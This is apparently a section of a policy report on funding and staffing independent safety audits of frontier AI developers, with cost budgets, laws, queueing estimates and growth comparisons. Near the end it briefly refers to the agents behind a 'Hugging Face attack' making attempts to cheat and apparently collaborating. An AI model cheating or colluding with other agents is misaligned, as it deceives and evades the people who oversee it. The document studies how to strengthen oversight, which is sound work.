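Bass thinks donors' wealth encourages evaluators to exaggerate the dangers of AI, because fear attracts both attention to Anthropic's models and money for regulation. On his account, a reassuring report would protect Anthropic and an alarming one would promote it, so almost any finding would confirm his charge. Checking whether METR treats comparable evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI differently would be more informative, but it would be difficult now because METR has much deeper access to Anthropic.

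Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Such stakes create a conflict of interest even if they have not changed any finding. METR could publish the amount each donor gives and ask large donors to report these holdings. A donor could also sell its shares, or give several years' funding in advance so that it could not cut funding over a particular report. Now that Anthropic is a public company, many pension funds and charities will own a few of its shares, so a sensible rule would set a threshold for holdings instead of excluding every shareholder.

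### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI developers fund audits without paying their own auditors directly. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding companies together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could also contribute.

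When they wrote the proposal in July 2025, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion.

Own calculation:

- Lowest contribution: $19 billion × 0.05% = $9.5 million
- Highest contribution: $100 billion × 0.05% = $50 million

Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The lowest annual contribution would be about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised in three years. The highest would be twice the roughly $25 million that private funders put into audits each year.

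An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Its independence would make it easier to comply with competition law, which restricts what rival companies may arrange together. The non-profit would require assessors to have a record of testing AI systems and good security of their own. It would also approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed. Assessors would rotate off a company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

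If developers paid into a voluntary fund that chose the assessors, an assessor's next contract would no longer depend directly on giving the developer a favorable report. The assessor would have to satisfy the fund, which has no product to sell. But the fund would depend on its contributors, and if two large developers threatened to leave after a harsh audit, its managers might choose more lenient assessors. A contract committing each company to pay for five years would reduce that risk. The fund also could not make a developer open its records unless the contract required it.

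Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contribution because some developers rent their data centres. A developer that spends $2 billion on its own equipment and $20 billion on rented compute would be assessed on only the $2 billion.

Own calculation:

- Contribution based on its own equipment: $2 billion × 0.05% = $1 million
- Contribution based on both: $22 billion × 0.05% = $11 million

A contribution based on total compute spending would treat companies that own their compute the same as those that rent it. It would also give companies less reason to change how they describe their spending.

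### Compulsory fees for drugs and nuclear power

A compulsory fee prevents a developer from threatening to stop paying its auditor. For decades, two American regulators have charged fees to the companies they supervise, and both choose who checks those companies.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began charging for drug reviews under a 1992 law. For fiscal 2026, a company generally paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application that included clinical data. Makers of approved prescription drugs also paid about $442,000 a year per product. The money goes to the FDA, whose staff examine the evidence. A company owes the application fee even if the FDA rejects the drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American regulator.

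One FDA drug application fee of $4.7 million would pay for about 10 staff-years of AI auditing at $470,000 each (own calculation). Drug companies pay the fee because they cannot sell the drug without approval, and the fees help the FDA decide faster.

Industry can still influence the terms of the FDA's fee programme, which expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance targets with drug companies. One target is to act on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within 10 months of accepting them for review. The FDA can meet this target without approving the drugs, but it has a strong reason to be quick because it depends on the next agreement. An AI regulator with a similar system could accept targets for answering developers' questions without promising to finish every investigation by a fixed date.

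The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from activities that Congress excludes. Reactor licensees pay an annual fee, and both licensees and new applicants pay by the hour for reviews and inspections. The standard rate for fiscal 2025 was $318 an hour. At that rate, Apollo Research's work at OpenAI would cost about 40% more than the earlier estimate of $940,000.

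Own calculation: 6 people × 87 days × 8 hours × $318 = about $1.33 million

Embedded evaluation borrows from the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as Bak-Coleman notes. They work at the power plants, but the NRC employs and assigns them. The plant's owner pays for the supervision and has no say in who carries it out. Congress sets the NRC's budget each year, so a company cannot shrink the agency by withholding its fee. But a company can lobby Congress, which in 2024 ordered the NRC to charge a lower hourly rate to applicants with advanced reactor designs.

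For AI, an annual levy on developers could pay for permanent staff and tools, and hourly charges could cover unusually demanding audits. A charge for each new model would work less well, because a developer could avoid it by calling the model an update. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. If the developers covered had a hypothetical combined revenue of $50 billion, a levy of 0.05% would raise $25 million a year (own calculation), as much as private funders provide now.

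The FDA and the NRC can also refuse permission, which private AI auditors cannot do. Without that power, a levy would still produce better-funded reports, but the developer could ignore them.

### Insurers and large customers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate audit. It could hire the auditor and charge the developer through the premium, or give a discount to developers that pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors, but they recommend no particular way of paying and call for more research, because there is little evidence on how well each works.

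An insurer has little financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays up to $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the loss. It would pay for checks that prevent frequent, moderate claims, but would gain little from an expensive search for risks that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Insurers also compete for customers, so one might accept an easier audit to win a large customer.

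Koivula and Tlaie write that AI failures could affect many policyholders around the world at once, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They want liability laws that make clear who must pay for harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit insurance cover.

Large customers, such as a defence ministry or hospital group, could make an audit a condition of purchase, choose the auditor and include the cost in the contract. This would work best for harms the customer itself would suffer, such as the model leaking patient records. Scholl warns that some buyers might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since other people would bear much of any harm.

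### Taxation

Tax funding lets an auditor work without any commercial tie to the developer. UK AISI's £66 million a year is less than £1 per person in Britain (own calculation, assuming 69 million people). The drawback is political control, as CAISI's experience shows. A budget fixed for several years and a legal duty to publish would limit the damage that one minister or official could do.

Making taxpayers pay to supervise very rich companies may seem unfair, and a government could recover the cost from those companies with a levy, as it does for nuclear power. But for some useful work, there is no company the government can charge. For example, a foreign developer can release an open-weight model without doing any business in the country that wants to test it, so taxes or donations would have to pay for that test.

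## How many audits are called for and what they would cost in total

No law in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside safety auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028, and Congress is considering a stricter federal duty. The five leading American developers have promised outside checks but have not committed to how often or how thorough they will be. Auditing those five would cost about $27 million a year if each major release got a short audit, and about $350 million a year if 100 auditors worked permanently inside each company (own calculations).

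### What the laws and pledges require

| Instrument | Who it covers | What outside checking it asks for | How often | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | An external auditor or evaluator checks that safeguards work | Not specified | September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Illinois act | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Audit of compliance and internal controls | Every year | January 2028 | Law |
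| California's SB 813 | Auditors who want state certification | None | – | Certification rules due by January 2028 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Every year | One year after enactment | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | A report at least every six months | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | Bill |
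| EU rules | Large developers of general-purpose models | Outside evaluation recommended | Not specified | – | Voluntary |

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence has four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The Accord sets no minimum for the auditor's access or staff, so a company could keep its promise with a few weeks of black-box testing or with a permanent team. Nobody can enforce the Accord, although IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage in which the signatories say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

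Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires one kind of audit and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and must assess its internal controls, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Much of that work is checking whether the developer follows its own safety framework, which takes less time than judging whether the framework is good enough.

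The five audits in Illinois would cost about $5 million a year in total (own calculation), assuming each costs about $1 million, the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. A developer that fails to commission the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Because the maximum first penalty is about the same as the cost of an audit, a company that feared the findings could choose to pay the penalty instead.

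California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, does not require any audits. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets developers choose whether to hire an independent verification organisation. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for certifying these organisations, so the first certificates may come later than that. The law may still encourage some audits, because a developer sued over harm from its model can present an audit as evidence, though not as conclusive evidence.

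The most demanding proposal is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would make very large developers hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only their own staff use. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, systems and interviews. It would have to file an extra report within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer held, and the government could order further assessments at any time. A verifier could hardly do this with occasional visits. If all five developers fell into the top tier, the bill would produce at least 15 reports a year (own calculation: 5 × (1 annual audit + 2 assessment reports)).

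The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee in the autumn. On 19 November one of them, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses. Ted Lieu, who is about to join the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects interest from both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican will still be president.

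The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, NPR reports. American developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. A developer could probably use one audit for both Europe and the United States, so the budgets below include no separate European audits. The European Commission can also order tests, but the number it will order is unknown.

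### Five developers and about 20 releases a year

Five of the Accord's six signatories are frontier AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly designs chips. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) also puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five.

A broader count could reach ten developers. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models, and the Illinois act would cover them if one passed its threshold. Several Chinese developers are also within about a year of the world's best, but they have made no comparable promise to admit American auditors. The budgets therefore use five developers, and a later calculation shows the effect of counting ten.

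No official list of major releases exists. Anthropic released at least six models between February and October 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5.5, Mythos Preview, and the closely related Mythos 5 and Fable 5, counted here as one. OpenAI released at least three: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. The estimate for the other three developers is an assumption.

Own calculation:

- Low: 6 + 3 + (3 developers × 2 releases) = 15 a year
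- High: 6 + 3 + (3 developers × 4 releases) = 21 a year

The budgets assume 20 audits a year because the counts for Anthropic and OpenAI are minimums. As a rough check, UK AISI tested more than 30 models in about two years, or roughly 15 a year, and it didn't test every model.

The definition of a major release could greatly change the number of audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, adding a feature or publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new risk assessment, and regulators would have six months to write the criteria. Developers update their products often, so a strict rule could easily double the number.

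### Budget one: an AAL-1 audit of every major release

Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000.

Own calculation:

- Low: 15 releases × $300,000 = $4.5 million a year
- Middle: 20 releases × $450,000 = $9 million a year
- High: 21 releases × $600,000 = $12.6 million a year

The middle figure would pay for about 19 staff-years at $470,000 each. The real cost might be lower, because an auditor doing six audits of one company in a year would not have to relearn the company's policies each time.

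This is the smallest of the budgets, but the audits it covers would miss weaknesses in a developer's security and any risky unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Budget two: continuing AAL-3 work at each developer

The AAL-3 estimate assumes three teams of six at each developer, as described earlier. It also assumes that each auditor uses $600 of tokens per working day, the average for OpenAI's researchers, and that each developer has two incidents a year that need an investigation as large as the Hugging Face inquiry.

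Own calculation for five developers:

- Staff: 5 × 18 people × $470,000 = $42.3 million
- Tokens: 90 people × 261 days × $600 = $14.1 million
- Investigations: 5 × 2 × $400,000 = $4 million
- Total: $60.4 million a year, or about $12 million per developer

Brundage and colleagues expected audits to cost "several million dollars" per developer. On a low reading of $3 million each, auditing five developers would cost only $15 million in total, enough to pay for about six people at each company.

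For now, the $60 million would pay for the staff an AAL-3 audit needs, but it could not provide that level's full assurance, which Brundage and colleagues considered out of reach in January. The teams could examine security, governance and unreleased models in depth, but could not yet rule out a hidden training run.

### Budget three: resident teams of 6, 30 and 100

A resident team works inside the developer all year. A team of six would be the same size as METR's present team at Anthropic. A team of thirty would allow six specialists in each of the five skills that a company-wide audit needs. A team of one hundred at a single developer would equal the highest estimate of how many people outside government now do this kind of technical work.

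The table uses the earlier assumptions about tokens and investigations, and includes the AAL-3 budget for comparison. All figures are our calculations, in millions of dollars a year for five developers.

| People at each developer | Auditors in all | Staff | Tokens | Investigations | Audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 22.8 |
| 18 (AAL-3) | 90 | 42.3 | 14.1 | 4.0 | 60.4 |
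| 30 | 150 | 70.5 | 23.5 | 4.0 | 98.0 |
| 100 | 500 | 235.0 | 78.3 | 4.0 | 317.3 |

The figures leave out the time that developers' employees spend helping auditors. If one employee helps every three auditors, as assumed earlier for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI, their time would add a third to the staff costs, and the developers would pay for it.

### Shared costs

Auditors at all five companies could use the same tests and methods and answer to the same oversight body, so funders would have to pay for each of these only once.

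Own calculation, with assumed team sizes:

- Building tests: 20 people × $470,000 = $9.4 million
- Human baselines for 50 tasks of 160 hours each: $3.6 million
- Research on the tools for AAL-3 and AAL-4: 4 projects × 8 people × $470,000 = $15 million
- Oversight of auditors: 10 people × $470,000 = $4.7 million
- Total: $32.7 million a year

The AAL-1 budget does not need to cover research on higher levels, so its share is $17.7 million, still almost twice the cost of the 20 audits. Ten inspectors would be too few for 500 auditors. Having one for every ten auditors would require 40 more inspectors and add about $19 million to the largest budget (own calculation: 40 × $470,000).

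### The totals compared with present funding

Private funders spend about $25 million a year on audits of frontier developers. Governments spend about $23 million, the midpoint of the earlier estimate, for a total of about $48 million. The table compares each budget with these amounts, in millions of dollars a year.

| Budget | Audits | Shared costs | Total | Total ÷ private funding | Total ÷ private and public funding |
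|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 for every major release | 9.0 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Resident teams of 6 | 22.8 | 32.7 | 55.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Continuing AAL-3 work | 60.4 | 32.7 | 93.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Resident teams of 30 | 98.0 | 32.7 | 130.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Resident teams of 100 | 317.3 | 32.7 | 350.0 | 14.0 | 7.3 |

These ratios overstate the shortfall somewhat because the $48 million includes only spending on examining named developers, and donors and governments already pay separately for some tests and research that auditors could share. For audits alone, the $48 million would cover the AAL-1 budget five times over and a team of six at each developer twice over. It would fall about $12 million short of the AAL-3 budget (own calculation: $60.4 million − $48 million).

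However, much of the current funding cannot be redirected. UK AISI controls most of the public half and sets its own priorities, and METR works far more on Anthropic than on Google or Meta. Equal coverage of all five developers would therefore require new money for most of the missing teams.

The AAL-3 total of $93 million is close to UK AISI's whole budget of about $88 million and to the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its duties. A single government could therefore afford it. Teams of 100 would cost about four times UK AISI's budget.

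### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the AAL-3 budget.

| Change | New total (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| None | $93 million |
| A staff-year costs $350,000 instead of $470,000 | $75 million |
| Ten developers instead of five | $154 million |
| Each auditor uses $7,000 of tokens a day instead of $600 | $243 million |
| 100 people at each developer instead of 18 | $350 million |

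Team size affects the total cost more than any other assumption, and it has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has run a 30-person audit of a frontier developer, so nobody knows how many more problems 30 people would find than six. A pilot at one company would cost about $20 million a year (own calculation: $98 million ÷ 5), and funders would learn more from it than from refining the salary figures further.

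Khan argues that evaluators will run short of experts and secure facilities before they run short of compute, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. That is probably true of ordinary tests, but auditors who use AI to read the records of thousands of agents could spend $7,000 a day or more on compute, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

### When a deadline outruns the tester

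If a law demands more audits than the available auditors can do, something has to give, and the wording of the law determines what.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. OpenAI's proposal says the duty should begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but capacity that is sufficient in 2027 may be insufficient a year later.

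At its current funding, CAISI plans to publish four model reports a year. If there were 20 major releases a year, 16 would have no published CAISI evaluation (own calculation).

Hiring enough people for the average workload wouldn't solve the problem, because releases do not arrive evenly. Suppose that each test occupies one team for 20 working days, the time that the AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need. Twenty releases a year then take 400 team-days, and one team has about 260 working days, so the average number of teams at work is:

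*a* = 400 ÷ 260 = 1.54

Two teams might seem sufficient. But if releases come at random times and cannot wait, the share that finds every team busy follows a formula that the engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone lines. With *n* teams:

Share untested = (*aⁿ* ÷ *n*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *aⁿ* ÷ *n*!)

| Teams | Releases that find no team free (own calculation) | Staff cost with six people per team |
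|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | $2.8 million |
| 2 | 32% | $5.6 million |
| 3 | 14% | $8.5 million |
| 4 | 5% | $11.3 million |

With two teams, about a third of new models would reach the public untested. With four, the share would fall to one in 20, but each team would be testing releases only about 36% of the time. A government auditor might call the idle time waste, although the teams could use it to build tests. The untested share is probably higher than the formula predicts, because developers often release models within days of a rival, so several audits would be needed at once.

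A longer testing window helps because testing can be delayed until a team is free. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, Newsday (2026) reported. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to PPC Land (2026).

Own calculation, at about 21 working days a month:

- 30-day window: 21 − 20 = 1 working day to spare
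- 90-day window: 63 − 20 = 43 working days to spare

The longer window would leave enough time for two other tests to finish before a model got a full test of its own. But it would delay the developer by up to three months, a long time when competitors release a new model every few weeks.

Private evaluators get even less time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even if those are all working days, that is 50% to 70% of the 20-day standard (own calculation). SecureBio reduced the scope of its test of OpenAI's Astra when the test was shortened. In such cases the company can truthfully say that an outsider tested the model, and the public may not notice how much the outsider left out.

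Khan suggests either funding the tester according to the number of models it has to evaluate or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would give the developer a reason to want a well-staffed tester, and the limit would prevent the tester from delaying a release forever. Anthropic has proposed a stronger rule, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. A shortage of testers would then hold up products instead of letting them through, and developers would probably press the government to hire more people or make the tests easier.

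Annual audits may also strain the supply of auditors, because in January 2028 every developer covered by the Illinois act will need one with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. If the experienced firms have no capacity left, a developer will have to choose between breaking the law and hiring someone less qualified. Hiring someone less qualified is cheaper, and the state's attorney general would have to prove that the auditor was not competent. Some developers may avoid the rush by commissioning a trial audit in 2027, which Levi and colleagues suggest they consider.

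The FRONTIER Act is designed to match demand for verifiers to supply. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, and regulators took the full six months to write the licensing rules and licensed no verifier before then, the requirement would begin no earlier than January 2029 (own calculation).

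The bill's condition is weak because it requires only one verifier with room for one client, which would start the countdown to the duty for all five developers. A better trigger would count how many clients licensed verifiers could take on, and apply the duty to one developer at a time. The bill also sets no such condition for its annual compliance audits, which would start a year after enactment even if no suitable auditor were available.

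## Auditing capacity compared with the size and growth of the developers

Anthropic has 50 to 100 times as many employees as there are technical auditors outside government, and it spends about 1,000 times as much on compute as private funders spend on auditing all frontier developers combined. These ratios don't measure how many auditors are needed to audit Anthropic, because some parts of an audit take almost as long at a small developer as at a large one.

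Most comparisons here use Anthropic because it had to publish its accounts before its IPO in November 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and Google and Meta run much larger businesses alongside AI.

### Money

In June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Donors pledged $71 million to METR in six months, which would have covered less than two days of that spending.

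Anthropic's actual bill was higher. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon are larger. Anthropic's own filings, which cover all its suppliers, show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, Hindustan Times reports. Over the first nine months, the cost rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

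Own calculation:

- June figure: $1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 365 = $41 million a day, so $71 million lasts 1.7 days
- First nine months of 2025: $14.4 billion ÷ 3.29 = $4.4 billion
- First nine months of 2026: $4.4 billion + $14.4 billion = $18.8 billion
- Third quarter of 2026: ($18.8 billion − $8.95 billion) ÷ 92 days = about $107 million a day
- METR's pledges at the third-quarter rate: $71 million ÷ $107 million × 24 = 16 hours

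Money that could support METR for three or four years would therefore pay for 16 hours of Anthropic's compute. Much of that compute serves customers, and an auditor has no reason to match it, so the comparison is better evidence of what a developer could afford than of what an auditor needs. The AAL-3 work estimated earlier would cost about $12 million a year per developer, which is less than three hours of Anthropic's compute spending. The full $93 million budget for all five developers, including shared costs, equals about 21 hours of that spending (own calculation: $93 million ÷ $107 million × 24).

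### People and compute

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, 170% more than a year earlier, Financial Express reports.

Own calculation:

- Employees for each member of METR's team: 5,300 ÷ 6 = about 880
- Employees for each technical auditor outside government: 5,300 ÷ 100 to 5,300 ÷ 55 = 53 to 96
- Employees a year earlier: 5,300 ÷ 2.7 = about 1,960
- Average growth: (5,300 − 1,960) ÷ 52 = about 64 people a week

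Anthropic thus adds more people in a week than METR employs. But many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees sell products or support customers, and an auditor would rarely need to examine their work. A comparison with safety staff would be fairer, but no current count is available. If safety staff make up 5% to 10% of the company, Anthropic has 265 to 530 of them, or 44 to 88 for each member of METR's team (own calculation).

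The gap in compute is much wider. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public can. The earlier estimate of auditors' compute credits, $1.0 million to $5.2 million a year, gives a similar ratio.

Own calculation:

- Anthropic's compute bill at the nine-month rate: $18.8 billion ÷ 273 days × 365 = about $25 billion a year
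- Compared with all auditors' credits: $25 billion ÷ $5.2 million = 4,800; $25 billion ÷ $1.0 million = 25,000

Even this understates the gap, because the credits are valued at roughly what customers pay, while Anthropic's bill is its actual cost.

An auditor can test a model with far less compute than a developer needs to train and serve it, but small tests can miss behaviour that appears only at scale. For example, a tester who could run only ten of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack might have seen ten separate attempts to cheat and no collaboration.

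Auditors also cannot tell how their compute compares with what a developer's own safety researchers use. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between improving its models and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Growth since 2024

Auditors have grown quickly by the standards of non-profits, but Anthropic has grown much faster. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, up 1,089% from 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

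| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Growth (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's annual spending | $8.2 million in 2024 | $18 million to $24 million (own estimate) | 2.2 to 2.9 times in about two years |
| METR's staff | 17 to 23 in 2024 (own estimate) | 32 to 50 | 1.4 to 2.9 times in about two years |
| CAISI's appropriation | $10 million in fiscal 2024 | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's major releases | 3 in 2024 | At least 6 in 2026 | At least 2 times in two years |
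| Anthropic's employees | 1,960 in September 2025 | 5,300 in September 2026 | 2.7 times in one year |
| Anthropic's compute bill, first nine months | $4.4 billion in 2025 | $18.8 billion in 2026 | 4.3 times in one year |
| Anthropic's revenue | $386 million in 2024 | $35 billion in the year to September 2026 | About 90 times in under two years |

The estimate of METR's 2024 staff is its $4.08 million payroll divided by average pay of $235,000 or $175,000. The revenue figure for 2024 is $4.59 billion divided by 11.89, and the latest revenue figure is 5,300 employees multiplied by the $6.6 million of revenue per employee that Financial Express reports.

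Anthropic is an extreme case. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year. METR's spending has grown about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year (own calculation, from the square roots of 2.2 and 2.9), so it is also falling behind OpenAI, though more slowly than it is falling behind Anthropic.

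If Anthropic's compute bill and METR's spending both kept growing at these rates, the ratio between them would increase six- to eightfold in two years (own calculation: (4.3 ÷ 1.7)² = 6.4; (4.3 ÷ 1.5)² = 8.2). Few companies can quadruple their largest expense every year for long, but Anthropic has already signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

Auditors' output has kept up better than their budgets. On its list of work, METR includes two reviews that each concern one named developer in 2025 and eight reviews, tests or attack exercises in the first 11 months of 2026 (own count). The list omits some evaluations that METR published elsewhere, so the true increase may be smaller than fourfold. Even so, METR's output has probably grown at least as fast as the number of Anthropic's releases. Revenue grew much faster, mainly because more customers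 paid to use the same models, and an auditor does not have to retest a model for each new customer.

### How long an audit stays useful

The faster models improve, the more often auditors have to repeat their work. METR's November study of Anthropic is the best evidence of how fast models are now improving inside a frontier developer.

METR's staff held about 15 interviews and spent the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks on the study. That is about $250,000 of staff time (own calculation: 2.5 × 11 ÷ 52 × $470,000), less than the earlier estimate of $400,000 for four people. Two Anthropic researchers helped throughout by collecting data, doing analysis and meeting the METR team frequently, according to Mowshowitz.

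METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

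Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models scored lower than they should have, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Staff surveys are also inconclusive. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.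 Since progress only doubled, staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, or other steps are slowing the research.

Still, Anthropic has not disputed the main finding. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

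Suppose a finding about a model's abilities stays useful until models have improved by a fixed amount, which used to take six months. If progress is now *s* times as fast, the finding stays useful for 6 ÷ *s* months.

| Speed of progress | Useful life (own calculation) | Audits needed each year (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earlier rate) | 6 months | 2 |
| 1.3 | 4.6 months | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 months | 4 |
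| 3 | 2 months | 6 |

METR's study took about two and a half months. At twice the earlier pace, findings from the first week were nearly out of date by the last, and at three times the pace they were already out of date. Four such studies a year at each of the five developers would take about 11 staff-years (own calculation: 2.5 × 11 ÷ 52 × 4 × 5). That would cost only about $5 million, but it would occupy between a tenth and a fifth of the field's technical staff. A resident team could save some of this time because it would not have to relearn the company's systems before each study.

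Anthropic's August risk report, which covered events only up to 15 July, shows how much a delay can matter. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, at least two of them after the cut-off.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

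Own calculation:

- Time from the cut-off to the review: 15 July to 5 November = 113 days
- Equivalent at the earlier pace: 113 × 2 = 226 days, or more than seven months

An early warning loses much of its value if it arrives after seven months' worth of progress. More broadly, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its use of AI in research may improve its models faster than it can develop and validate safety measures for them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

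Findings about governance stay valid longer. A weakness in how the board approves releases will remain until someone changes the process, however quickly the models improve, so an annual check may be enough.

### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Regulators rarely publish how many resident examiners they have at each bank, so Anthropic's comparison of these examiners with METR's team is hard to check against current numbers. In 2012, about 110 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, with about 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks.

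The bank then had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 for each examiner (own calculation). METR's team of six has one person for every 880 Anthropic employees, so it is larger relative to the company than the bank's examination team was, but only about one-eighteenth of the size in absolute terms. The absolute number matters because a team of six can include only one or two people with each skill, however small the company is.

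A large team can also look in the wrong places. In the "London Whale" affair of 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, where neither regulator had stationed examiners. Access to the whole company would have done little good unless someone had decided to look there. Similarly, access to all of an AI developer's many internal models does little good unless auditors decide to examine the right ones.

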